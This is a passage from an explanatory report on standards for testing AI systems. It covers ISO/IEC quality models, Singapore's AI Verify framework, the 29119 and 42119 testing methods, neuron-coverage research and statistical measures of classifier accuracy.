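ISO and IEC are revising both documents. National bodies voted on a draft second edition of 25059 from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025). In June 2026, ISO and IEC still listed it as a Draft International Standard, with voting closed. CEN's entry lists July 2027 as the European edition's publication date.

The draft's product quality model has nine characteristics and 46 sub-characteristics, six of which are specific to AI. Of those six, only environmental sustainability is new. The draft also adds a separate model for AI services, with qualities such as traceability, which here means how well someone can trace a service's results to users' needs. The draft still mentions fairness only in a note.

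The revision of 25058 matters more for testing. On 25 July 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project to replace the Technical Specification with a full International Standard, which they say will contain a set of quality measures for the models in 25059. In June 2026, the project was still at the start of the preparatory stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. If the 36-month limit runs from the registration date, SC 42 has until July 2028 to reach the approval stage, or up to a year longer with an extension. Standard measures for the new qualities could therefore come five years or more after ISO/IEC named those qualities.

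### What AI Verify checks

In May 2022, two Singapore regulators, the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched an early version of AI Verify for companies to try. IMDA now publishes the framework with the AI Verify Foundation. The code became open source in June 2023, and a new version of the framework added generative AI in May 2025. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* names 12 organisations that took part in consultations, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines.

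The AI Verify framework covers 11 principles. For each, it lists outcomes to aim for, processes that should lead to them, and the evidence a company should keep. For every process, the company ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. A developer can do this alone, or an external auditor can use the same list. The 2025 edition, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, contains 112 processes and labels five of them as technical testing.

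| Principle | Processes | Labelled as technical testing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 0 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 0 |
| Safety | 17 | 1 |
| Security | 14 | 0 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 |
| Fairness | 11 | 2 |
| Data governance | 6 | 0 |
| Accountability | 16 | 0 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 0 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 0 |
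| Total | 112 | 5 |

The Foundation's website has a slightly different breakdown, with 106 checks.

The explainability test applies to traditional AI, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. It calculates how much each input, such as income, contributed to the model's output. One fairness test compares error rates between groups, using a metric the system's owner chooses. The other fairness test and the safety test are for generative AI. Both combine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. The robustness test applies to both types of AI.

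The count of five is slightly low, because some of the other processes also involve measurement. For reproducibility, a company should run the same input several times and check that the outputs stay within limits the owner accepts. A company that buys a model should check the seller's accuracy claims by running the model on the company's own test data. Under the framework, the results of these checks count as documentary evidence.

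Even for the five technical tests, the tick only records that the company ran the test. A company whose hiring model makes twice as many mistakes about women as about men could truthfully tick "yes" under fairness if it had measured the gap and kept the results. Under the framework, people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the safety test scores are acceptable.

The Foundation has mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The two match well, since most of the 112 processes deal with how an organisation works: whether it trains its staff, keeps records, assigns responsibilities and has a plan for incidents. These practices can matter as much as a test score, because a company that monitors its system after release may catch a failure that no laboratory test would have found. But as with ISO 9001, good marks for these practices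 don't measure how the product performs.

### One test and one checklist item

The robustness test (process 6.1.1) and a transparency check (process 1.1.2) show how much each approach leaves unspecified. In the robustness test for traditional AI, the tester measures a model's accuracy on a dataset, adds noise to the data and measures the accuracy again. For generative AI, the tester makes small changes to the questions in a benchmark, such as adding typing errors or substituting synonyms. In the transparency check, the company confirms that it has told the relevant people that its product uses AI.

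| What has to be fixed | Robustness test | Transparency check |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | An AI system, but not whether to test the model alone or the whole product | The company's letters, notices or internal messages |
| Property | Keeping up performance when the input is noisy | Having told relevant people that the product uses AI |
| Procedure | Measure, add noise, measure again; the type and amount of noise are open | Find a document that shows the communication; who counts as relevant is open |
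| Metric | Two accuracy figures, with no rule for combining them | None |
| Acceptance threshold | None | In effect, that a document exists |
| Report | Results from a tool, in no set form | A ticked box, the document and an optional explanation |

The choices left open in the robustness test can decide the result. Suppose an image classifier is right 95% of the time on clean photographs, 90% with slight blur and 60% with heavy blur. A tester who uses slight blur reports a loss of 5 percentage points and one who uses heavy blur reports a loss of 35, though both have followed the instructions. It is also unclear how to compare the two accuracy figures. A fall from 95% to 90% and a fall from 60% to 55% are both 5 points, but the first system has lost about 5% of its correct answers and the second about 8%.

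The missing threshold is a smaller problem than these choices, because a law or contract can set the threshold if a test-method standard doesn't. The standard itself has to specify the amount of noise. If each tester chose it, a regulator who set a maximum loss of 10 points would be setting a different requirement for each company.

Two assessors are more likely to agree on the transparency check, because they only have to confirm that a document exists. However, passing the check doesn't show that customers are informed, since a sentence on page 14 of the terms and conditions might earn a "yes" even if no customer ever reads it.

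Transparency could be tested with users. For a neighbouring process, which covers whether users know they are dealing with an AI system, AI Verify suggests interviews or questionnaires after people have tried the system, and studies that record their misunderstandings. A committee could turn this into a procedure in which 200 people use a chatbot for five minutes, each answers the same question about who or what replied, and the testers report the share who knew it was a machine. Someone would still have to decide how to choose the 200 people and what share is enough. AI Verify has only checklist items for transparency partly because testing it takes people as well as software, which makes it slower and more expensive.

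### What the 2025 pilot found

In 2025, IMDA and the Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tested generative AI in real applications. They found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board. Shameek Kundu of the Foundation said the technology was not good enough "to blindly trust and say it's working". IMDA and the Foundation used the pilot's lessons in a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing generative AI applications.

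Relying on experts makes a test harder, but not impossible, to standardise. A standard can specify how many experts rate each answer, what instructions they receive and how they settle disagreements. Test design is harder to standardise, because an expert who chooses suitable questions for a hospital's chatbot is making choices that a standard would normally specify in advance.

The AI Verify Foundation also accredits AI testing firms for 12 months at a time, after assessing whether they are technically capable and can operate reliably. This gives buyers some assurance about the tester. But without a common method, two accredited firms could test the same chatbot and report figures that nobody can compare.

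### What a toolkit standard would have to fix

AI Verify's software tests traditional AI, and its companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests generative AI. Shared software provides some uniformity without a committee because code defines a formula more exactly than prose does. Companies that run the same version with the same settings on the same data should get the same result. But versions change, and other toolkits may calculate things differently. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) also describes reports that companies can customise and an open design that lets outsiders add their own tests.

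A standard would have to cover at least four parts to make results from different toolkits comparable. The last column of the table lists the projects that seem closest to each, judging by their titles in ISO's June 2026 catalogue of SC 42's work.

| Part of the toolkit | What a standard would fix | Closest SC 42 project in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input formats | How the tool receives the model, test data, correct answers and group labels | ISO/IEC 25623, on describing machine-learning models (early stage) |
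| Metric definitions | The formula, and which cases to include | ISO/IEC 25058, on quality measures (early stage); ISO/IEC 4213, on performance in four kinds of task (Draft International Standard) |
| Configuration records | Versions, settings and data for each test run | ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging (awaiting its final vote) |
| Test report | The minimum contents | None specifically for AI test reports |

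Input formats can change a test's result. In a fairness test, some records may lack the person's age. If one tool discards these records and another treats "age unknown" as a separate group, they can report different gaps between groups for the same model. A standard format would need a rule for missing values as well as column names, and it would need to cover different types of model. In 2023, AI Verify's toolkit supported only models trained on labelled examples unless someone wrote an extension.

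A metric's definition has to cover awkward cases, such as missing answers. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests, gets 50 harmful answers and receives no answer to 200 because of technical faults. The rate of harmful answers is 5% of all requests, or 6.25% of the requests that the chatbot answered. Both definitions are reasonable, but if the limit were 6%, the chatbot would pass under the first and fail under the second. A committee can define both rates under different names and leave the choice of limit to someone else.

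Configuration records let another tester repeat the work. AI Verify's reproducibility principle already covers much of the record needed for the model, including the code version, the training data and the training settings. A test run needs its own record of the versions of the toolkit and any added tests, the exact questions, the type and amount of noise, and the settings that control how much a model's answers vary. SC 42's logging project is the most advanced related work, but its title refers to logging by AI systems, which differs from recording how someone tested them.

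ISO/IEC's general rules already list the basic contents of a test report. An AI test report would also need the number of attempts and some indication of the result's uncertainty. It should list every test the company ran on the system, including those it stopped or repeated. Otherwise a company could try ten kinds of noise and publish only the result for the one its model handled best.

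## Adapting software testing methods to AI systems

Software testers already have a set of international standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series. Part 1 covers concepts, part 2 the testing process, part 3 documentation and part 4 techniques for choosing test cases. ISO and IEC have adapted the series to AI in a Technical Report in 2020 and a Technical Specification in November 2025.

ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020) is a 52-page introduction, mainly for testers new to AI. It covers black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, and white-box testing of neural networks, which also examines what happens inside the network. Because it is a Technical Report, it contains no requirements. A review of it closed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC still list it as published.

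The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, found the 2020 report too general to use. It said that most techniques get only a few sentences, and that the passage on adversarial attacks describes them without explaining how to test whether a system can withstand them. The institute also objected to some definitions. In machine learning, a false positive is usually a false alarm, such as a cancer warning for a healthy patient. In the report, it is a test that passes when it should have failed. Each meaning makes sense in its own field, but a hospital and a software tester could agree on a limit for false positives while using the term differently.

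### The test oracle problem

Testers of payroll software can work out an employee's correct pay from the contract and the tax rules, which serve as the test oracle. ISO/IEC describe the lack of such an oracle as the main challenge in testing AI, because testers can't tell whether a test has passed or failed if they can't determine the expected result.

The usual substitute is a set of hand-made labels. The Johner Institute argues that a medical-device maker could hardly tell its certifier that it doesn't know the desired output. The maker has to know whether its system should find cancerous tissue on a particular scan, and it decides this when it labels the test data. This objection is fair where experts can answer the question, but labeling is slow. If three radiologists each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 scans, they spend 250 hours in total.

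Labels can also be wrong. They are usually called "ground truth", but ISO/IEC's definition of the term includes a note that they need not match the real world. Suppose a system correctly sorts 98% of scans into healthy and diseased, and 3% of the labels are wrong, independently of the system's mistakes. The system and the labels agree when both are right (0.98 × 0.97) or both are wrong (0.02 × 0.03), a total of 95.1% of scans. The system would fail a test with a pass mark of 96%, although its true accuracy is 98%.

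For some questions, nobody can supply the correct answer in time for a test. A bank may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. ISO/IEC's July 2025 draft on verification and validation gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers have tested among mostly human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, the traffic changes, and it becomes hard to know in advance what result a test should have. Other tasks have many right answers. Two good translations of a paragraph may share few words, so a tester can't judge the system's translation just by comparing it with a stored one.

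Several testing techniques can be used when it is hard to judge whether an output is correct. A tester can instead check whether an answer changes when it shouldn't, whether two systems agree, or which of two systems does better. These checks are easier, but none of them is enough to show that an output is correct.

### What the 2025 specification requires

SC 42 prepared ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) with SC 7, the software-engineering committee that wrote the 2020 report. Unlike that report, TS 42119-2 contains requirements, so a company can claim to conform to it.

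Under 42119-2, testers must follow 29119-2 for the testing process and 29119-3 for the documentation. Where testing can wholly or partly deal with a risk, someone must also choose an appropriate treatment based on how serious the risk is. Parts 2 and 3 of the 29119 series are the only normative references, meaning outside documents whose content counts as a requirement. The normative references do not include Part 4, which contains the testing techniques and the measures of how thoroughly someone has applied them. Testers therefore have to plan, run and record tests in a set way but have a wide choice of what to test and how.

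The tester's risk assessment guides that choice. Suppose a company makes a camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians. The company lists what could go wrong, such as the system missing children at dusk. It then estimates how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are, perhaps noting that the training data contains few images of children at dusk. It combines these estimates into a level of risk, ranks the risks and decides how to treat each one. For the risk of missing children at dusk, it might check whether the data represents children adequately and then test the model on pictures of them in that light.

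This approach is useful because a film recommender doesn't need the same tests as a car's brakes, and no committee can foresee every product. But two makers of similar pedestrian detectors could judge the same risk differently, run different tests and both conform. A company doesn't always have to treat a risk by testing, because ISO/IEC accept that it may sometimes do better to accept the risk, transfer it or make a contingency plan. Of the six things a test standard has to settle, 42119-2 gives the most guidance on the test report, but it doesn't give a buyer comparable figures for two products.

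The plan for ISO/IEC 42119-2 seems to have changed before publication. In a draft-stage catalogue entry, ISO/IEC said the document would show how to use AI metrics with testing techniques. The published scope emphasises risk and doesn't mention metrics. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, reports that the document cites its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, though testers are free to ignore these examples.

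### Metamorphic testing

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Nobody needs to know the right answer for either input. For the pedestrian detector, the steps could be:

1. Collect 1,000 street photographs without labels.
2. Run the detector on each and record whether it answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".
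3. Mirror every photograph from left to right and run the detector again.
4. Count the photographs for which the answer changed.

A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in a mirror image, so the detector's answer should never change. If it changes for 37 photographs, the detector was wrong about exactly one image in each of those 37 pairs, so it made at least 37 mistakes in 2,000 classifications. The tester can find these mistakes without an oracle, and people need to look at only those 37 photographs to see which answers were wrong.

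The detector gave matching answers in the other 963 pairs, but it may have been wrong about both pictures in a pair, so these pairs could contain up to 1,926 more mistakes. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" would pass the test because its answers would never change. The test sets a lower limit on the number of mistakes but can't show that a system is accurate.

A standard would have to specify which relations to check, and these depend on the application. A mirrored image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, but mirroring turns a "keep left" arrow into "keep right" and moves the heart to the wrong side of a chest X-ray. For a lending model, a tester might require that a higher income never lowers the chance of a loan, all else being equal, but the bank would first have to agree that lending should work this way.

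The standard would also have to specify the size of each change. ISO/IEC give the example of a picture of a dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog when the picture is slightly lighter or darker. Two laboratories can't run the same test until they have a number for "slightly". They would also need to agree on how to choose the pictures and how many changed labels are too many.

The software-testing standard 29119-4 has one clause on measuring the coverage of metamorphic tests and another for combinatorial tests (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021). Under 42119-2, however, the use of metamorphic testing depends on the risk assessment, and the tester also has to choose the metamorphic relations.

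### Back-to-back testing and A/B testing

Back-to-back testing uses a second system as the oracle. The tester gives both systems the same inputs, compares their outputs and investigates each disagreement. ISO/IEC call the second system a pseudo-oracle, since it can be wrong too. The second system could be an existing product, a version built by an independent team or one written in another programming language.

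The method depends on the two systems making different mistakes. Suppose one pedestrian detector is wrong on 4% of images and another on 5%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 8.6% of images, and the comparison misses only the 0.2% that both get wrong. If they learned from the same flawed data, they might both be wrong on 3% of images and disagree on only another 3%. The lower disagreement rate looks better, but neither detector is more accurate, and the comparison now misses most of each one's mistakes.

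Rewriting a system in a second programming language is weaker protection for AI than for ordinary software. Rewriting a payroll program can expose a mistake in the original code, but a new machine-learning system trained on the same data may well repeat the original system's mistakes. A standard would have to specify how independent the second system must be, perhaps by requiring different training data as well as different code. It would also have to define when two outputs agree, which is simple for yes-or-no answers but harder for price forecasts, which could differ by 1% and still count as the same. TS 42119-2 leaves the choice of method to the tester, and the 2020 report's examples don't establish how much independence is enough.

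A/B testing is a statistical way of finding out which of two systems performs better. A company typically assigns some of its users at random to version A and the rest to version B, then compares a result such as the share of users whose problem a chatbot solved. The company can do this without knowing the right answer to every question, as long as it can count the result.

Detecting a small difference between two versions takes many users. If version A solves the problem for 700 of its 1,000 users and version B for 715 of its 1,000, the gap is weak evidence that B is better, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in nearly half of such trials. With 10,000 users for each version and the same success rates, chance would produce a gap at least that large in only about one in 50 trials.

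Even a clear win for B doesn't show that B is good enough, since both versions could be poor. The result can also mislead if users say that a problem is solved when they have accepted a wrong answer. A standard for A/B tests would have to specify what to count, how to divide the users, how many to include and when to stop. Otherwise, a company could check the results daily and stop when its preferred version happened to be ahead. The standard would also need to define when a system is too risky to try on the public. A company that uses 42119-2 makes these decisions itself.

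### Combinatorial testing

Many failures occur only when several conditions coincide. A pedestrian detector may work in daytime fog and on clear nights but fail on foggy nights. In combinatorial testing, the tester lists the conditions and their possible values, then chooses test cases that cover particular combinations.

Suppose five conditions (weather, light, distance, type of pedestrian and clothing) can each take four values. Testing every combination requires 4⁵ = 1,024 tests. Pairwise testing includes every pair of values from any two conditions at least once, which here requires only 16 tests. The rows below give the weather, the columns give the light, and each cell is one test.

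| Weather | Daylight | Dusk | Night, lit road | Night, unlit road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 m, adult, dark clothes | 20 m, wheelchair user, reflective clothes | 40 m, person with pram, pale clothes | 80 m, child, bright clothes |
| Rain | 20 m, child, pale clothes | 10 m, person with pram, bright clothes | 80 m, wheelchair user, dark clothes | 40 m, adult, reflective clothes |
| Snow | 40 m, wheelchair user, bright clothes | 80 m, adult, pale clothes | 10 m, child, reflective clothes | 20 m, person with pram, dark clothes |
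| Fog | 80 m, person with pram, reflective clothes | 40 m, child, dark clothes | 20 m, adult, bright clothes | 10 m, wheelchair user, pale clothes |

Five conditions with four values each form 10 pairs of conditions. Each pair of conditions has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 tests. This set of 16 covers each pair of values exactly once.

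Using fewer tests leaves some combinations untested. The table includes a child in dark clothes, a child on an unlit road, and dark clothes on an unlit road, but no test combines all three, which may be the most dangerous case. The 16 tests cover only a quarter of the combinations of three values. Covering all of them would take at least 64 tests.

Machine learning systems need more tests per combination than conventional software. A payroll program that mishandles a combination will normally do so every time, so one test exposes the fault. A detector may find one child in fog and miss the next, so each cell needs many images. If a tester wants the 299 successes in a row that show a failure rate below 1%, the 16 cells need 4,784 images, and all 1,024 combinations would need 306,176.

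A standard would have to specify the conditions, their values, the combinations to cover and the number of cases for each. Requiring "combinatorial testing" would leave most of this open, because ISO/IEC define the term to include "each choice" testing, in which every value appears at least once, as well as pairwise testing and testing of all combinations. Someone who reports a combinatorial test of this detector might have tried 4 cases, 16 or 1,024.

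A committee could reasonably require pairwise coverage, because anyone can calculate it and 29119-4 already has a clause on combinatorial coverage. Writing a list of conditions that suits both cars and medical scanners would be harder. TS 42119-2 treats a technique and its coverage measure as ways to deal with a particular risk, so the tester decides how many combinations are enough. The Johner Institute complained that the 2020 report didn't explain whether or how combinatorial testing works for images.

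### Adversarial testing

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. To look for one, a tester makes small changes to an image that the model classifies correctly and checks whether the model's answer changes. The oracle is the assumption that such small changes don't affect the right answer. This resembles a metamorphic test, except that the tester searches for the most harmful change instead of applying the same change to every image.

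Test results depend on how hard the tester searches for failures. One tester might try 100 random changes to each image and find no failures. Another, with access to the model's internal values, might calculate which pixels to alter and make the model fail on most of the images. The first tester's clean result would be due more to the weak search than to the model's reliability.

A standard would have to specify the permitted changes, the search method, the number of attempts and how much the tester may know about the model. It would also need updating as attackers found better methods. Under 42119-2, a company can leave these tests out if it sees little danger of attack. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that no change within a stated limit would make an attack succeed, which no search can do.

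### Testing the data and testing again after release

TS 42119-2 adds two stages to the usual sequence of software tests. The tester examines the data and then the model, after testing small units of code and before checking how the parts work together. If a product contains several models, the tester carries out both stages for each one.

Data tests can often use simple oracles. A recorded age of 240 is an error, a label should be one of the permitted values, and two identical records may be duplicates. A tester can also check whether any test data appears in the training data. If 1,000 of 5,000 test images were also training images, a model that got all of those right and 90% of the others would score 92%, two points more than it would on entirely new images.

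Representativeness is harder to check because the tester needs something to compare the data with. Street photographs from Norway may represent Norwegian winters well but be useless for a car sold in Singapore. A standard could require the maker to state where and for whom the product is intended, then prescribe how to compare the data with those places and people. According to ISO, SC 42 has published six documents on data quality in the ISO/IEC 5259 series, including one on measures. 42119-2 lists representativeness testing as one example of a treatment that a tester can select.

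According to the Johner Institute, the 2020 report recommends testing a system for bias with data that is free of bias. This advice is circular, because a tester would first need a way to tell whether the data is free of bias.

After release, an AI system can get worse even if nobody changes it. This is known as drift, and the two documents define it differently. The 2020 ISO/IEC document defines drift as any change in the model's behaviour over time. ISO/IEC 42119-2 defines "concept drift" as a change in the statistical properties of the input data that makes the model perform worse. For example, an unchanged fraud detector can perform worse when criminals change their methods.

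ISO/IEC say it is essential to monitor a model in use by periodically repeating its initial tests. This will detect changes in the model. But an unchanged model will normally get the same score on the same test data, however much the world has changed. To detect drift in the world, a tester needs new data, and usually new labels.

Suppose a fraud detector was right in 95% of cases at release, and three months later it is right in 91% of 1,000 new cases. The margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the detector has almost certainly got worse on current cases. With 100 new cases, the margin would be about 5.6 points, and the drop could be chance. A standard would have to set how often to test, how many new cases to use, how to label them and how large a drop requires action. The specification's advice to repeat tests leaves these decisions to the company.

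### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. High coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct, but tests can't reveal faults in code they never run. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because processing even a single image usually runs nearly all the code.

In 2017, the team behind a testing tool named DeepXplore proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron here is a small unit of calculation that receives numbers and passes on another number. The tester sets a threshold and counts a neuron as covered if its output reaches the threshold for at least one test:

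neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons

If a network has 1,000 neurons and the first test image activates 300, coverage is 30%. If the second image activates 280, of which 60 are new, coverage rises to 36%. Researchers hope that tests with higher coverage will trigger more of the network's behaviour and so reveal more faults.

The choice of threshold can make the coverage figure meaningless. The Johner Institute points out that the 2020 report counts a neuron as active when its output is above zero, which suits some types of neuron but not others. A sigmoid neuron always outputs a number between zero and one, so a network of sigmoid neurons would reach 100% coverage with its first image.

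Researchers have proposed many other criteria. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts only outputs beyond the normal range. "Surprise coverage" compares the network's reaction to a test with its reactions to the training data. The 2020 report has entries for six measures, including neuron coverage, and 42119-2 has a clause on specialist coverage measures.

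In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage criteria work for language models, applying seven criteria to five models on four language tasks. To see whether coverage responds to errors, they compared inputs that made the models fail with inputs that merely contained noise. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage. Coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new, whether or not they exposed a fault.

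The criteria did better at measuring variety. Coverage tracked how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, and how many categories they came from in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more inputs that made the model fail. Ren and colleagues give the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. Either gain is small for a method that must record the outputs of a huge number of neurons. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which an outside laboratory may not have.

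Earlier experiments, mostly on image models, also had mixed results. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a comparison in which the older criteria tended not to be good at both detecting errors and measuring variety.

A newer criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that it lacks properties a tester would expect of any coverage measure. For example, adding tests can lower coverage. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, the spread, measured as variance, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

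NLC's inventors tried to keep the score from falling when tests are added by ignoring any test that doesn't raise it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final score is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so nobody can turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues still think it could help programs that generate tests automatically.

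A committee could standardise how to calculate basic neuron coverage by fixing the threshold and the layers to count. But it couldn't justify a pass mark such as 80%, because the evidence doesn't show that tests with 80% coverage find noticeably more faults than tests with 60%. Until someone finds a criterion that predicts faults, it is more sensible to leave coverage to the tester, as 42119-2 does, than to require a number.

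### Verification and validation analysis

TS 42119-3, the next part of the series, covers other ways of checking an AI system. National bodies voted from 18 July to 12 September 2025 on a first draft, which went back to the committee at the end of October. The second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), entered the approval stage on 6 February 2026. MLCommons has described part 3 as published, but the American National Standards Institute's online shop lists the second draft as the latest version.

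The July 2025 draft covers simulation, evaluation and formal methods (mathematical proofs). Evaluation includes benchmarks and calibration checks, which measure how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right.

Simulation lets engineers try dangerous situations safely and repeat them cheaply. ISO/IEC class it as analysis that complements testing, although many engineers would call driving a car through simulated traffic a test. The results depend on how closely the simulator matches the real product and its surroundings.

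*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of testing a self-driving golf cart. In one, the software drove through an entirely virtual road scene. In the other, the real cart ran on rollers in a room, facing printed panels showing people or cars. The cart recognised objects with a neural network and measured distance with lidar, which uses laser light.

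Three problems appeared only in the room. The network often failed to recognise the printed car and labelled the panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. A single false signal to brake brought the cart to a complete stop before it could speed up again. The lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. The printed panel was unrealistic, so the "bed" mistake is weak evidence of how the cart would perform on a road. The braking fault was more useful to find because it revealed a flaw in the cart's specification.

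Bloomfield and colleagues couldn't repeat the virtual tests exactly, because the simulator took about a minute to process 57 seconds of data and its timing varied from run to run. If a result changed after a software update, they couldn't tell whether the update or the simulator had caused it.

A standard for simulation would therefore have to specify how closely simulated sensors must match real ones, how much the timing may vary, which situations to include and how many results to confirm with the real product. Under the July 2025 ISO/IEC draft, an organisation can use simulation, formal methods, evaluation or any combination of the three, depending on its requirements and the kind of system.

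## Measuring accuracy and robustness

SC 42's general testing documents let each company choose its own tests, but the committee has also written documents on particular measurements of accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is how often a system gives the right answer. Robustness is how well it maintains its performance when the input is noisy, unusual or deliberately altered.

| Document | Subject | Status |
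|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Technical Specification, October 2022 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 4213 | Performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | Draft International Standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Technical Report, March 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal (mathematical) methods for robustness | International Standard, August 2023 |
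| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods for robustness | Draft International Standard |

Researchers were already measuring accuracy and robustness when SC 42 was formed, and they had been ranking classifiers by their errors for decades. Once people agree on the labels, a computer can count the mistakes, which leaves little to argue about. Many robustness tests don't need labels because they are metamorphic tests, which check whether a change to the input has the expected effect on the output.

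### Counting a classifier's errors

A classifier sorts items into classes, such as scans into diseased and healthy. Suppose a hospital tests one on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show disease. A table of its right and wrong answers, called a confusion matrix, might look like this.

| | System answers "diseased" | System answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diseased patients | 40 | 10 |
| 950 healthy patients | 20 | 930 |

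In TS 4213, ISO (2022) gives formulas that turn these four numbers into metrics.

| Metric | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 970 ÷ 1,000 = 97% |
| Recall | Share of diseased patients the system finds | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of "diseased" answers that are right | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients the system clears | 930 ÷ 950 = 98% |
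| F1 score | A combination of precision and recall | 80 ÷ 110 = 73% |

ISO warns that accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. If 95% of patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" will be 95% accurate but miss every diseased patient.

TS 4213 also covers tasks with more than two classes and tasks in which one item can have several labels. If a system gets nine of a photograph's ten possible labels right, the exact match ratio counts the photograph as a failure, while the Hamming loss counts one error in ten. The specification includes both measures, as well as entries for speed and energy use.

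Much of the document is about keeping comparisons between models fair, which is harder than writing the formulas. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare. That data must not overlap with the training data, and developers must not use any information from it when they adjust a model's settings.

Removing duplicates isn't always enough to make the test set independent of the training set. ISO gives the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both sets, the model can recognise the voice and recall the answer, which it couldn't do with a new speaker. The way people collected the data can also reveal the answer. If all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, a classifier can score well by using sharpness alone.

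A company that follows these rules can still choose its own metric and test data, because the right metric depends on the use. Recall may matter most for a screening programme, and precision for a spam filter. The specification lets a buyer ask for "recall under TS 4213" and know which formula the seller will use, but it doesn't specify what level of recall the buyer should require.

### The wider draft

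According to ISO, the draft International Standard will replace the specification and add three tasks: regression (predicting a number, such as a house price), clustering (grouping similar items without labels) and recommendation (choosing items a user may like).

Each of these is harder to score than classification. Suppose one model misprices each of ten houses by €10,000, while another prices nine correctly and misprices the tenth by €100,000. The mean absolute error is €10,000 for both. The root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is €10,000 for the first model and about €31,600 for the second. A bank that fears a single large error would choose the root mean square error.

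Clustering may have no correct answer. For example, a shop could sensibly group its customers by what they buy or by when they visit. Someone testing a film recommender usually learns how users reacted to the films they saw, but can only guess how they would have reacted to the rest. A standard can define metrics for these tasks, but the metrics need more interpretation than an error count.

ISO (2026) registered the draft on 29 May 2026, and it was still a draft in November. A separate document for language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, had reached the committee stage in ISO's June 2026 list.

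### How many test cases are enough?

The classifier in the example made 30 errors in 1,000 scans, or 3%. Another 1,000 scans from the same hospital might have produced 24 errors or 37. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The 95% interval here runs from roughly 2.1% to 4.3%. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

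The interval for recall is much wider because only 50 of the patients had the disease. Finding 40 of the 50 gives a recall of 80%, with an interval of about 67% to 89%. Reporting only the headline figure hides this difference. Halving the width of an interval requires about four times as many cases.

Sampling error also affects what a pass mark means. Suppose a contract allows an error rate of up to 4%. If the rule is that the measured rate must be within the limit, a system can make up to 40 errors in 1,000 cases and pass. If the top of the 95% interval must be within the limit, it can make only 27. The example system, with 30 errors, passes under the first rule but fails under the second, so a standard or contract has to state which rule applies.

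Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, 299 cases without a failure are enough. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000, because a system that fails once in 10,000 cases on average still has a 5% chance (0.9999^30,000) of passing that many without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,400.

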